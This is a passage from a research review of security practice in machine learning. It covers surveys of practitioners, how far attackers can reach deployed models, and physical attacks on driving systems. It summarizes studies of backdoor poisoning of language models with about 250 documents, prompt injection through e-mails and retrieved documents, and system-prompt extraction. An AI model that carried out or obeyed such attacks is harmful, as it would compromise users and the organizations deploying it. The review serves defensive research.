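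Recent papers still describe a shortage. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) attributes practitioners' low awareness largely to how little universities teach the subject, but it relies on earlier studies, so it is not evidence of conditions in 2025. *AI Security Literacy* (2026), which proposes a curriculum for schools, finds that rigorous material on testing models against attacks exists almost entirely at expert level, which matches what the interview participants thought of research papers.

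Kakkad and colleagues tried a more accessible format with 15 students. They built two capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which players manipulate a practice system until it reveals a hidden code. In the harder one, players carried out a poisoning attack by feeding misleading messages to a bakery's chatbot until it no longer recognized orders for a popular cookie. Afterward, more students rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, a belief that kept some of Mink and colleagues' participants from learning about attacks. But the students had volunteered as security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts, and the researchers questioned them immediately after the exercise, without a comparison group. So the study doesn't show that the exercise would persuade a skeptical data scientist, or that the effect would last.

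### Tools and dedicated teams since 2023

The free toolkits have grown. According to Cankurt's guide *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, updated in March 2026, that Python library contains more than 30 defenses and over 55 attacks and works with all the major machine learning frameworks. Choosing among the defenses still requires someone who knows which attack matters and how much accuracy the firm can give up.

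Teams may install the library to improve security, but it needs maintenance like any other software. *CVE-2026-31229*, an entry in the Debian Linux project's list of known vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in versions up to 1.20.1 in which one component loads model files without a standard safety restriction. An attacker who can plant a malicious file where the component will load it can run code on the company's computers during a robustness test. The flaw affects only firms that use this component.

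Responsibility for AI security now seems clearer than it was for many of the 21 participants. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 300 IT and security professionals, *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), security teams led the protection of AI in 53% of organizations. In Microsoft's undated survey report, *Accelerate AI Transformation with Strong Security*, 45% of organizations had a dedicated team for the security of generative AI and another 35% planned one. Google paid for the Alliance's survey and helped write the questions, and Microsoft sells AI security products. Security professionals may also overstate their own department's role. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, however, 20% of respondents did not know who would be ultimately responsible for AI at their organization.

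An organization can have a team on its chart and still not test its models. The advisory firm IANS surveyed 113 chief information security officers for *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026). Two thirds of their organizations had a separate AI policy, but 71% had never tested their AI systems against attacks, and 37% called such testing a low priority for now. If all of the 37% belong to the untested group, they make up about half of it. The rest may want to test but lack the means. A lack of in-house expertise is one likely reason, since half of the respondents in Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026) named it as a top barrier, though Pentera sells security testing and benefits from that answer.

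These polls are mostly about generative AI and their respondents are security chiefs, whereas Mink and colleagues interviewed people who built predictive models. The polls can't show whether those data scientists would answer differently today.

Obstacles remain even where companies have hired people to attack their own models. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on 17 interviews with people in China who test generative AI or work closely with testers. Most of the testing concerned harmful content rather than the attacks that Mink and colleagues asked about, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience with it. They too described organizational resistance and inertia that made their work less effective, and some risks emerged only after the product reached users.

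## A survey of 271 practitioners on what outsiders can reach

The engineer who expected attackers to break into the company's back end had overlooked its public interface. How often such a mistake matters depends on how many companies let outsiders query their models. In a 2023 questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners about this and compared the answers with the access that research papers assume. They concluded that the papers often assume too much access, although each of the six attacks they considered was possible against some respondents' systems.

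### The sample and the missing answers

The survey ran from April to July 2023. Each respondent described one AI project, and those with several could choose which one, for example their favorite. About 52% had models in production, 18% were getting them there, and another 18% were evaluating uses or starting development. A third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees and 28% at companies with more than 1,000. Healthcare accounted for 15.5% of the sample, cybersecurity for 13.7% and the automotive industry for 9.2%.

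Only 201 of the 271 respondents answered every question. The researchers kept the other 70 replies and reported how many answers were missing for each question. They calculated most percentages from all 271 respondents, including those who skipped the question, which lowers the published shares. If 40 of 100 people say yes, 40 say no and 20 skip the question, the published share for yes is 40%, although half of those who answered said yes.

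### What third parties can reach

The researchers combined each respondent's four answers about whether third parties could reach the training data, submit queries, see the model's parameters and see its outputs.

| Open to third parties | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Queries only (as printed) | 7.4% |
| Training data, queries and outputs | 2.6% |
| Queries, parameters and outputs | 1.8% |
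| Everything | 1.8% |
| Rarer combinations | 3.4% |
| At least one answer missing | 25.1% |

The "queries only" row is probably a labeling error. The printed rows imply that at least 46.4% of respondents allow queries, but the paper's text gives 39.5%. Switching the query and output columns gives 39.0% for queries and 46.4% for outputs, which fits the text's totals of 39.5% and 49.1%. The 7.4% of respondents in that row would then let outsiders see results without submitting inputs, as a website that publishes automated forecasts does.

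The error affects the paper's advice. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on evasion by attackers who can submit inputs but see no outputs, and on model stealing by attackers who see outputs but can't submit inputs. With the columns switched, the sample contains many systems of the second type and hardly any of the first.

The researchers also worked out how many systems met the requirements of each attack.

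| Attack | What the attacker needs | Respondents whose systems allow it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Queries and parameters | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Queries and outputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Queries and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Queries and outputs | 37.3% |
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and queries | 4.7% |

Black-box evasion, model stealing and membership inference need the same access, yet their percentages differ slightly, and the paper doesn't explain why. A little over a third is a fair summary of all three. White-box access is much rarer, but Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a review of poisoning research, that white-box attacks are still useful for testing defenses because they represent the worst case.

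The figures may leave out a company's own customers, an important group of attackers. Grosse and colleagues count "employees and clients" as having access within a company, which they distinguish from third-party access, meaning access for anyone. They also don't report separately how many respondents chose the answer "under access control".

The researchers seem to have counted "under access control" as closed, at least for training data. They report that 194 respondents (71.6%) kept their training data inaccessible, but the percentages they give for this group's data sources fit a group of 121 people and can't come from 194. The other 73 probably chose "under access control". If the researchers treated queries the same way, a model that serves only paying customers would count as closed, although any of those customers could attack it.

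Some respondents may also have reported no access because they had not launched their product yet. The researchers found no significant correlation between access and the maturity of a company's AI projects. But because they ran 56 tests, they required p-values below 0.0009. With about 220 answers, a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.22 to meet that threshold, so they could have missed a modest link.

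Outsiders' access was not significantly linked to respondents' knowledge of security or AI security either. In the survey of 139 practitioners, by contrast, people who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning were more concerned about attacks. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend on the business model, the application or the industry. For example, a company that sells automatic house valuations has to answer queries from strangers no matter how much its developers know about attacks.

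### How much training data an attacker could alter

The 6.6% figure for poisoning is a poor measure of how many systems attackers could poison. Respondents were asked whether training data was "accessible", which may only mean that outsiders can read it. A hospital that publishes its training data for other researchers doesn't let them change its own copy. Attackers could also poison a company's locked database by altering web pages before the company collects text from them.

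Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners what share of their training data came from public sources. They compared the answers with the share that attackers alter in published experiments, relying mainly on a review by Cinà and colleagues that focuses on image recognition.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers altering this much | Backdoor papers altering this much | Respondents with this much public data |
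|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | – | under 30.3% |
| No answer | – | – | 20.7% |

Thirteen of the 17 poisoning papers and 20 of the 32 backdoor papers altered 10 to 30% of the data, a range that few respondents reported. This is partly because the questionnaire offered "10%-15%" and "25%-50%" but nothing in between, so a respondent with 20% public data had to choose a wrong answer or skip the question. The researchers mark the figures for the two highest ranges as estimates, so the survey can't show exactly how rare the middle range is.

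The comparison also overstates how much data an attacker can reach. A company may take 30% of its data from the web, but an attacker who owns a few websites controls only a tiny part of that. The comparison is too strict about how much data an attacker must alter, because an experiment that alters 20% of the data doesn't show that altering 2% would have failed.

An attack that requires altering 5% of the training data could work against any company that takes at least that much from sources the attacker can alter. Grosse and colleagues put 40.6% of respondents in this group, treating all public data as alterable.

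Later research suggests that poisoning a language model depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data, which had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models'.

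If 250 documents are enough for an attack, a company can be exposed even when only a small share of its training data is public. Suppose it trains a language model on 10 million documents and takes 1% of them from the web. An attacker would have to supply 250 of those 100,000 public documents, or one in 400. If a company had only 1,000 training records, 250 would be a quarter of the data, and somebody would be more likely to notice.

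One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create a backdoor, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The behaviors that Souly and colleagues tested were fairly simple, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models (trained existing models further on a smaller dataset), but their experiments don't show that a fixed number of records would poison a fraud detector or a medical classifier.

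### How many queries an attack needs

For evasion and model stealing, the researchers compared the number of queries that attacks need with the number that respondents allow. They took the evasion figures from *Back in Black* (2021), in which Kaleel Mahmood and colleagues reviewed 20 papers on black-box attacks, and the model-stealing figures from a separate review of 40 papers.

| Queries | Black-box evasion papers | Model stealing papers | Respondents allowing this many |
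|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100–1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000–100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | – | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | – | 19.1% |

The attacks in eight of the 11 evasion papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set their query limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues present this as a mismatch between research and practice. The 4.8% greatly understates how many systems are exposed, because an attacker who needs a few hundred queries can also attack a system that allows thousands.

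An attack that needs 500 queries fits the limits of at least 24.1% of respondents. This total includes those who allow 1,000 to 100,000 queries (7.4%), more than 100,000 (1.1%) or an unlimited number (15.6%). Another 4.8% allow 100 to 1,000 queries, which may or may not be enough, so the share could be as high as 28.9%.

These percentages are calculated from a total that includes the 19.1% who did not answer, which has the same effect as assuming their systems were safe from the attack. Excluding them raises the shares to about 30% (24.1 / 80.9) and 36% (28.9 / 80.9).

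| Treatment of missing answers | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| None of these systems allow 500 queries | 24.1% | 28.9% |
| Leave them out | 29.8% | 35.7% |
| All of these systems allow 500 queries | 43.2% | 48.0% |

Leaving out the missing answers is reasonable if the people who skipped the question resemble those who answered it, but they may not. Some may have skipped it because they had no deployed model, and others because they didn't want to reveal a weakness.

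Attacks that need fewer queries reach more systems. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an evasion attack needing fewer than 100 queries could target between 28.8% and 44.4% of the models in the sample, counting missing answers as safe.

However, the two query counts being compared use different units. The slides for the conference talk *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) give the number of queries needed "per attack point", meaning for each input the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The questionnaire asked how many queries a third party could make during the entire time the model is available.

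A fraudster who wants to get ten altered photographs past an insurer's model might therefore need 5,000 queries rather than 500. Only the 16.7% of respondents who allow more than 100,000 or unlimited queries would certainly permit that. Some of those who allow 1,000 to 100,000 might too, which would raise the share to at most 24.1%. But an attacker may be able to reuse what they learned from the first photograph or spread the queries over several accounts.

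The group that allows no queries is also doubtful. The published questionnaire has no option for "none", and its lowest is fewer than 10. Elsewhere, the researchers list three groups of respondents who allow fewer than 10 queries, totaling 26.3% of the sample. The table's "under 100" row holds only 15.5%, so most of these people must be in the "none" row.

Some of them may allow a few queries, which were usually enough for the 2022 attack on Google's image service. Most membership inference attacks need only one query per record, so almost any limit that lets customers use the service also permits these attacks.

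### Routes that the access questions miss

A company can be exposed even if it gives outsiders no direct access. Of the 121 respondents in the breakdown of closed training data, 51 (42%) took at least 1% of their data from public sources, including 12 who took more than 75%. The survey didn't cover how carefully companies checked public data before using it.

Reused models give attackers another route. Almost half of respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they used no such models. A company that fine-tunes an image model on its own photographs may keep those photographs secret but know little about the data its supplier used. Cinà and colleagues describe a common form of fine-tuning in which the company keeps the part of the model that extracts image features and trains only the final classification step. A backdoor in the retained part could therefore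 survive fine-tuning. A malicious supplier has reason to keep the model accurate on ordinary images so that it passes the customer's tests.

Attackers can also avoid queries with a transfer attack, in which they build an adversarial example on a substitute model trained on similar data and submit only the finished version. *Back in Black* separates these attacks from those that refine an input through repeated queries. A limit of 100 queries can't stop an attack that sends one input, though the attacker needs suitable data and can't be sure the example will work on the real model. Query access is the wrong test for a camera in a public place, because anyone can put an object in front of it.

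The survey also recorded only the access that practitioners knew about. A developer may report that nobody outside can query a model, unaware that a configuration error has opened it to the internet. No study has checked these respondents' systems, but internet scans show that open model servers are common.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, looked for servers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Ollama has no built-in login. A standard installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but a common way of installing it in a container (a self-contained software package) can open it to the internet. Many tutorials also tell users to allow connections from other computers.

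The researchers scanned the internet's entire IPv4 address space almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found an average of about 13,250 open servers a day and 152,137 different addresses over the year. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, while 10.3% appeared on at least 90. Ollama's interface lets callers use, copy or delete a model, so an outsider could have far more access than a customer who can only send queries.

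*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), an earlier scan covering 15 programs for running language models, found 320,102 public services, many of them insecure. Neither scan counted companies. Some servers belong to hobbyists, some may be open on purpose, and one server can appear under several addresses. The scans therefore can't show how many of the 271 respondents were wrong about their own systems.

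### What hosted language models have changed

The 2023 questionnaire left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so its figures describe companies that train or adapt models. The figures remain relevant to spam filters, fraud detectors and other predictive systems. But since 2023, many companies have instead built products on language models run by a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

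Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied AI agents through a survey and 20 case studies. Of the 20 case-study teams, 17 used closed models and 14 did no fine-tuning or other further training. These results show that questions about a company's own training data and parameters don't fit many of the newer products, because the provider controls both and the company usually can't inspect them. They don't show that fine-tuning has declined from the 48.1% in the 2023 survey, because the two studies sampled different kinds of systems.

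A limit on queries also restricts an attacker less than it once did. If a company builds its customer service assistant on a commercial model, an attacker can often buy access to the same model and practice on it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies, describes a tool that can distinguish 42 language model versions with over 95% accuracy after only eight exchanges with an application. An attacker could use it to find out which model to practice on. The attack may still fail against the finished product, because the company adds its own instructions, data and filters.

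The targets of theft have also changed. A company that rents its model has no parameters of its own for anyone to steal, but its system prompt, the instructions it gives the model, may contain valuable work. Zhou and colleagues report that researchers have extracted such prompts from commercial products with simple text queries.

Other customers of the same provider can also be attackers. To save computing time, some providers store parts of earlier requests and reuse them when a new request begins the same way. The faster response can reveal that someone else recently sent similar text. In a late 2024 audit of 17 commercial providers, researchers detected this storage at eight, seven of which shared it between users. The 2023 questionnaire had no question that would have revealed this risk.

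The largest change comes from prompt injection, which may require neither an account nor any view of the output. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, document or e-mail that the model reads. In one test that Zhou and colleagues cite, hidden instructions succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4, a 2023 model, in 24% of cases. In another experiment, researchers targeted a system that looks up documents before answering. They added five malicious texts for each targeted question to a collection of millions, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time, without any change to the model's training data.

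Restricting an agent to internal use therefore protects it less than it protected a predictive model. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 52% of deployed agents mainly served a company's own employees, and interviewed teams said they often started with internal use because errors there did less harm. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text to an assistant that reads the employee's incoming mail, even though the 2023 survey would have counted that assistant as closed because outsiders can't query it or see its answers.

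## What makers of vehicles and other perception systems say about physical attacks

Strangers can affect what a camera on a public road records. Engineers who build perception systems are well placed to know whether people try to mislead those systems, but researchers have rarely asked them. The evidence consists mainly of a few remarks in general surveys and two studies of how developers test automated driving. There is far more academic work on attacking automated vehicles, though most of it does not test a complete vehicle.

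### Remarks in the general surveys

Physical adversarial examples received no votes in Microsoft's 2020 ranking, whose sample included no makers of cars or drones. Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks chosen from the top six in that ranking, so they did not ask about physical attacks. They also compared only two industries, healthcare and IT security, with the rest of the sample. About eight respondents worked in computer vision, too few for a useful comparison.

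Two of the survey's three evasion cases involved vehicles, though the respondents who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The paper quotes "autonomous vehicle image recognition errors leading to dangerous path planning". Path planning is the step in which the vehicle decides where to drive, so the camera model's errors had affected the vehicle's decisions. Glare or a dirty lens could have the same effect as a deliberate attack.

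The later survey of 271 practitioners included about 25 people from the automotive industry, but its main results combine their answers with everyone else's. Separate figures would be imprecise anyway, because even a random sample of 25 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

The strongest statement from the defense sector came from a data scientist who handled classified military data and told Mink and colleagues that adversarial machine learning was a concern "because we see it all the time". The remark was about such attacks in general, and it is unclear from the published excerpts whether any of them involved cameras or other sensors. The data scientist's clients often did not ask for protection, and the team had to persuade data suppliers that the threat was real. Working in defense evidently doesn't guarantee that an engineer thinks about attackers, since the engineer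 who considered computer science and cybersecurity separate fields had worked on radar for a defense contractor.

There is firmer evidence of attacks on face recognition than on other perception systems, although it comes from incident reports rather than surveys. The people who wore masks to fool ID.me's identity checks and those who impersonated Ant Group's customers stood to gain money, and both companies had a reason to look for fraud. Carmakers have no similar set of disputed payments to alert them to an altered road sign.

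### What testers of automated driving put first

For *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2023) interviewed 13 people at seven Swedish companies, four of them vehicle manufacturers, about how developers find critical scenarios, the driving situations that most need testing. Ten of the 13 defined these as situations that could endanger the vehicle or other road users. When judging whether a scenario was worth testing, the interviewees talked most about how likely it was to occur where the vehicle would operate. They also worried about missing important situations, the cost of collecting data and the poor quality of simulators.

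The practitioners barely mentioned attackers. One specialist in testing and safety strategy wanted tests to include malicious behavior by other road users, and noted that a major safety standard does not list vehicle hijacking among its critical scenarios. Neither is a physical adversarial example, because a driver who cuts in front of an automated car to make it brake has not fooled its perception, and a hijacker takes control of the vehicle. Two engineers at another company rotated images and covered parts of them to find inputs that their perception model got wrong. An attacker might search in a similar way, but the engineers said they did this to find their system's limits.

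The interviewers prepared questions about scenarios and testing, not security, so the participants' silence about it is weak evidence that they were unconcerned. Their companies may also have had security teams that dealt with attackers. The interviews are better evidence of how testers rank risks. Several participants wanted to know how likely each scenario was, and some proposed accepting a dangerous scenario if it was rare enough.

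This makes sense for accidents but can mislead when somebody causes the event on purpose. A particular arrangement of stickers on a stop sign may never occur by chance in a billion kilometers of driving, but an attacker can create it in a minute. Ordinary driving data therefore can't show how likely an attack is.

Some of the participants' proposals would help against attackers anyway. One engineer thought a vehicle should slow down or pull over when it encounters something it can't classify, such as a horse-drawn carriage. This could limit the damage from an object made to confuse the model, but it would not help if the model classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign with high confidence.

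Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, addressed the subject more directly with a questionnaire for 100 people who test automated driving. They planned it in three sessions with four professionals from two car companies and a research institute. The first two sessions did not cover attacks, and they added the topic after reviewing the academic literature.

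Fifty-four of the 100 respondents had carried out adversarial testing, and 47 of those used defenses such as adversarial training. This seems far more than the general surveys found. But 59 respondents worked at research institutes, and the paper doesn't break down the figure by employer, so in principle all 54 could be academics. Adversarial testing also includes changes to digital images that nobody could reproduce on a road.

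Another question was closer to physical attacks. Twenty-seven respondents tested sensors. The paper names jamming (drowning out a sensor's signal) and spoofing (sending the sensor a false signal) as significant threats to them. Judging by the percentages, 23 of the 27 combined several sensors so that one could check another, and looked for anomalies in the data. Five had added physical protection such as shields.

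Industry and academia differed most clearly when the researchers asked some respondents to explain the shortcomings of their testing. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 73 answers.

| Topic of the answer | From industry | From academia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied corner cases (rare, difficult driving situations) | 23 | 20 | 43 |
| Better defenses against attacks | 3 | 16 | 19 |

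The paper doesn't report how many of the 73 answers came from each group, but its table shows that at least 23 came from industry and at most 50 from academics. Attacks therefore came up in at most 13% of industry answers (3 of 23) and at least 32% of academic ones (16 of 50). The paper concludes that industry is less concerned about attacks, and these figures support that for the people who answered. However, it reports 27 follow-up participants, so some people probably gave several answers. The "attacks" here also include intrusions into the vehicle's communications and leaks of private data.

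Respondents said they did not use adversarial training because it takes a lot of computing power. Many said it could also slow the system's reactions, which is often unacceptable in a moving car. One respondent thought vehicle security would not get enough attention, "maybe only until the accident happens".

### Public roads and private models

The usual survey questions about access work poorly for these systems. A carmaker may honestly say that third parties can't query its model, because the model runs inside the car, even though anyone can show the camera an object. If the carmaker instead counts this as querying, its answer exaggerates the danger, because showing the model an object is much easier than finding one that will fool it.

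*Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) examines 14 published evasion attacks relevant to automated driving and identifies four things that such attacks may require.

| Requirement | Use to the attacker | Obstacle outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | Calculating which changes will mislead the model | Manufacturers keep them secret |
| Model outputs | Improving an attack through repeated attempts | The attacker needs the vehicle's own recognition model |
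| Direct control of the input | Changing individual pixels | The attacker has to break into the vehicle's internal network |
| A physical object | Reaching the camera from outside | The attacker must know the vehicle's route, and the object must work in changing conditions |

Only the last of these is open to any passer-by. Outputs are harder to get from some products than from others. An attacker can buy a publicly sold car and drive it past altered signs on private land. Without access to the software, the attacker may learn only whether the car brakes, which is much less informative than a numerical score. A driverless taxi is harder to practice on because its operator controls where it goes.

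The attacker could develop the attack on a substitute model instead, but Marchiori and colleagues cite research in which simple manipulations often work better than attacks transferred this way. Covering a stop sign with a bag, for instance, takes no knowledge of machine learning. It would also mislead a human driver, so a carmaker could reasonably call it vandalism and leave it out of a survey on adversarial machine learning.

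Academic researchers often avoid the access problem by attacking models they can download. For *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues used OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system that people install in their own cars. They altered the image of the vehicle ahead in recorded videos and measured how much this changed OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to it.

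When the vehicle ahead was within 20 meters, random noise caused an average error of 0.3 meters, while a calculated attack caused one of 34 meters. A developer who had tested the system only with random noise would have thought it robust. By contrast, a separate model that detects stop signs found more of the signs under the same type of calculated attack (89%) than under random noise (63%). An attack that works well on one part of a driving system may therefore have little effect on another.

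Neither result shows what would happen on a road. The researchers changed the pixels of each video frame directly, which a person with a sticker can't do. They also used recorded video. If a real car brakes in response to a wrong estimate, its camera's next image will be different, which may stop the attack from working or make its effects worse.

### How researchers test attacks on vehicles

Academic interest in these attacks grew quickly. A 2017 paper argued that makers of autonomous vehicles need not worry about adversarial examples in object detection, but two papers in 2018 demonstrated physical attacks on camera-based detectors. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected 53 papers on attacks and defenses from 2017 to 2021 in a "systematization of knowledge" (SoK) review. Several members of the team worked for the security division of Baidu, which runs a driverless taxi service, so at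 least one developer's staff have studied the problem closely.

A more recent review, *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), analyzed 48 papers from 2019 to 2025. The two reviews have different selection rules and overlapping periods, so their totals don't show that interest has fallen and can't be added together.

Shen and colleagues found that researchers had tested 25.4% of the attacks and defenses they reviewed on a whole driving system, including the steps that turn a recognized object into steering or braking. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the share was only 7.4%. These figures include tests on simulated vehicles, so the share tested on a real one is even lower. Reviews of related fields found much higher shares, 94% for speech and speaker recognition and 100% for drones. The gap exists partly because a suitable test vehicle costs about $250,000.

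Testing the whole system matters because later steps can correct a camera model's mistakes. Many vehicles have a tracker, which keeps a record of an object for a while after the camera model stops detecting it. Suppose a tracker drops an object only after 60 missed frames in a row (two seconds of video). If an attack hides the object in 98% of frames and each frame is independent, it will hide the object for all of a given 60 frames only about 30% of the time (0.98^60). Real frames are not independent, because an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the true chance could be higher. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that even a 98% success rate against the camera model may not be enough to affect tracking.

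They also simulated attacks on stop sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the camera model often contradicted the results for the vehicle's behavior. A high attack success rate reported for a camera model is therefore a poor guide to whether a car would run the stop sign.

Other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and warnings that prompt the driver to act, may also intervene. Most attack studies leave these features out, according to *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025). That study included several of them, but only in simulation and with a simplified model of how drivers react.

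Not all the evidence from whole-system tests is reassuring. *AD²* (2026) describes simulated attacks on end-to-end driving systems, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving actions. Disturbing only some of the video frames made the vehicle drive significantly worse. Such a network has no separate tracker that designers can count on to smooth out the errors. The paper also notes that few attack researchers use closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actions affect the sensor data it receives next.

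The evidence for combining sensors has a similar gap. Most of the sensor testers in Liao and colleagues' survey relied on this defense, which should stop an attacker who fools only the camera. Khan and colleagues found that 16 of the 48 papers they reviewed proposed it, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question. Only six papers examined attacks on the combination itself. In one, researchers designed objects that interfered with the camera, radar and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) at the same time.

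About two thirds of the attacks in the 2022 review also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the system. This gives companies some reason to doubt that the published attacks threaten their products, but without whole-vehicle tests, they also have little evidence that their products are safe.

### What a dedicated survey would have to ask

Of these studies, Liao and colleagues' questionnaire comes closest to surveying vehicle makers about attacks, but it is mainly about testing. A dedicated survey would need separate results for cars, robots, drones, face recognition and military systems, because the attackers and their motives differ. Researchers should question the perception, safety and security teams at each company, since any of them might handle a problem such as an altered sign, and they might use different names for it.

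| Topic | Question to ask | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | How serious would a deliberately misleading object be, compared with snow, glare or a damaged sign? | Testers may rank scenarios only by how often they occur naturally |
| Experience | Has anyone used an object, sign or light to mislead your sensors? Was it deliberate, accidental or unclear, and how do you know? | The two vehicle replies could not settle intent |
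| Access | Can an outsider buy or borrow the system, test it repeatedly and see what it recognizes? | Anyone can show an object to a camera, but practicing is harder |
| Defense | Which other sensor, map, software step or person would catch the error, and have you tested this on a complete system? | Protecting the camera model is only one way to prevent harm |

Researchers could also ask how strong the evidence for each threat is. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels, from theoretical research unconnected to driving up to a vulnerability that someone has exploited in practice. Such a scale would let researchers distinguish a company that has read about an attack from one that has suffered it.

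Confidentiality would be a serious obstacle. Song and colleagues asked companies for general views rather than details of their work, to avoid touching on secrets. Questions about successful attacks are more sensitive, and companies might answer them only anonymously and in broad ranges.

The researchers would also need to record how much each system is used, because ten suspicious signs in a million kilometers of driving is a much higher rate than ten in a billion. Even if 100 randomly chosen companies answered and none reported an attack, about 3% of all companies could still have been attacked. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would include no attacked companies about 5% of the time (0.97^100).

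## Business polls and expert rankings of AI security risks

Since companies began using chatbots and other language models, governments, industry bodies and security firms have polled businesses about AI security in general. In these polls and in recent expert rankings, evasion seldom appears by name, and poisoning usually ranks below newer risks such as prompt injection, data leaks and AI agents. This change is partly in vocabulary, because the newer terms cover some of the same attacks.

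### The newer concerns

Prompt injection, in which hidden instructions redirect a language model, can do more damage through an agent than through a chatbot that only writes answers, because an agent can also send email or run code. Confidential information can leak without an attacker, such as when an employee pastes a contract into a public chatbot or a model reproduces a passage from its training data.

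Data leaks were the leading concern about generative AI in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), at 34%, followed by the advance of "adversarial capabilities" at 29%. A year earlier the order was reversed, with adversarial capabilities at 47% and leaks at 22%. "Adversarial" here refers to what attackers can do with AI, not to adversarial examples, so neither answer measures concern about evasion or poisoning. The Forum discusses prompt injection as one way of manipulating agents. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* reports that the 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included top executives, academics and cybersecurity leaders from civil society and the public sector.

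The Forum also writes that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. However, the title of its chart suggests that respondents were asked whether each risk had increased or decreased. If so, 87% said that AI-related vulnerabilities had increased, and no other risk had a higher share. A respondent could give that answer and still consider ransomware a bigger or faster-growing problem.

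Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, asked 25 AI developers in Europe to rank five categories of privacy risk by urgency and found little consensus among them either. The developers talked most about how companies manage data, models that memorize and leak it, and harmful applications such as deepfakes. Most knew of ways to reduce the risks, but few had adopted any beyond a handful of methods such as anonymization. The 2020 questionnaire by Boenisch and colleagues found a similar gap between awareness and defenses, although the 2025 study covered only privacy and general-purpose AI.

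### One attack under two names

The security organization OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications that use large language models. Prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, supply chain weaknesses, and data or model poisoning. The list has no separate entry for evasion.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used this list to compare three methods of threat modeling. In threat modeling, a team draws a system's components and the data that flows between them, then uses the drawing to find possible attacks. The researchers applied the methods to a small company's system that reads customers' e-mails and attachments and writes market reports. Four of its processes used a language model from Microsoft's cloud service. The table shows which of the main risks each method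 found.

| Risk and its place on the OWASP list | AIaaS framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (1) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information (2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain weaknesses (3) | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning (4) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excessive agency (6) | No | No | No |

Excessive agency means giving a model more power to act than is safe. All three methods missed it, although it is one of the main worries about agents.

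The first "no" in the table is debatable. The AIaaS framework includes evasion, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe as manipulating inputs from outside to change a model's behavior or bypass the intended processing. A hidden instruction in a customer's e-mail fits that description. But they matched a threat to an OWASP category only when the correspondence was clear, so they did not count evasion as prompt injection.

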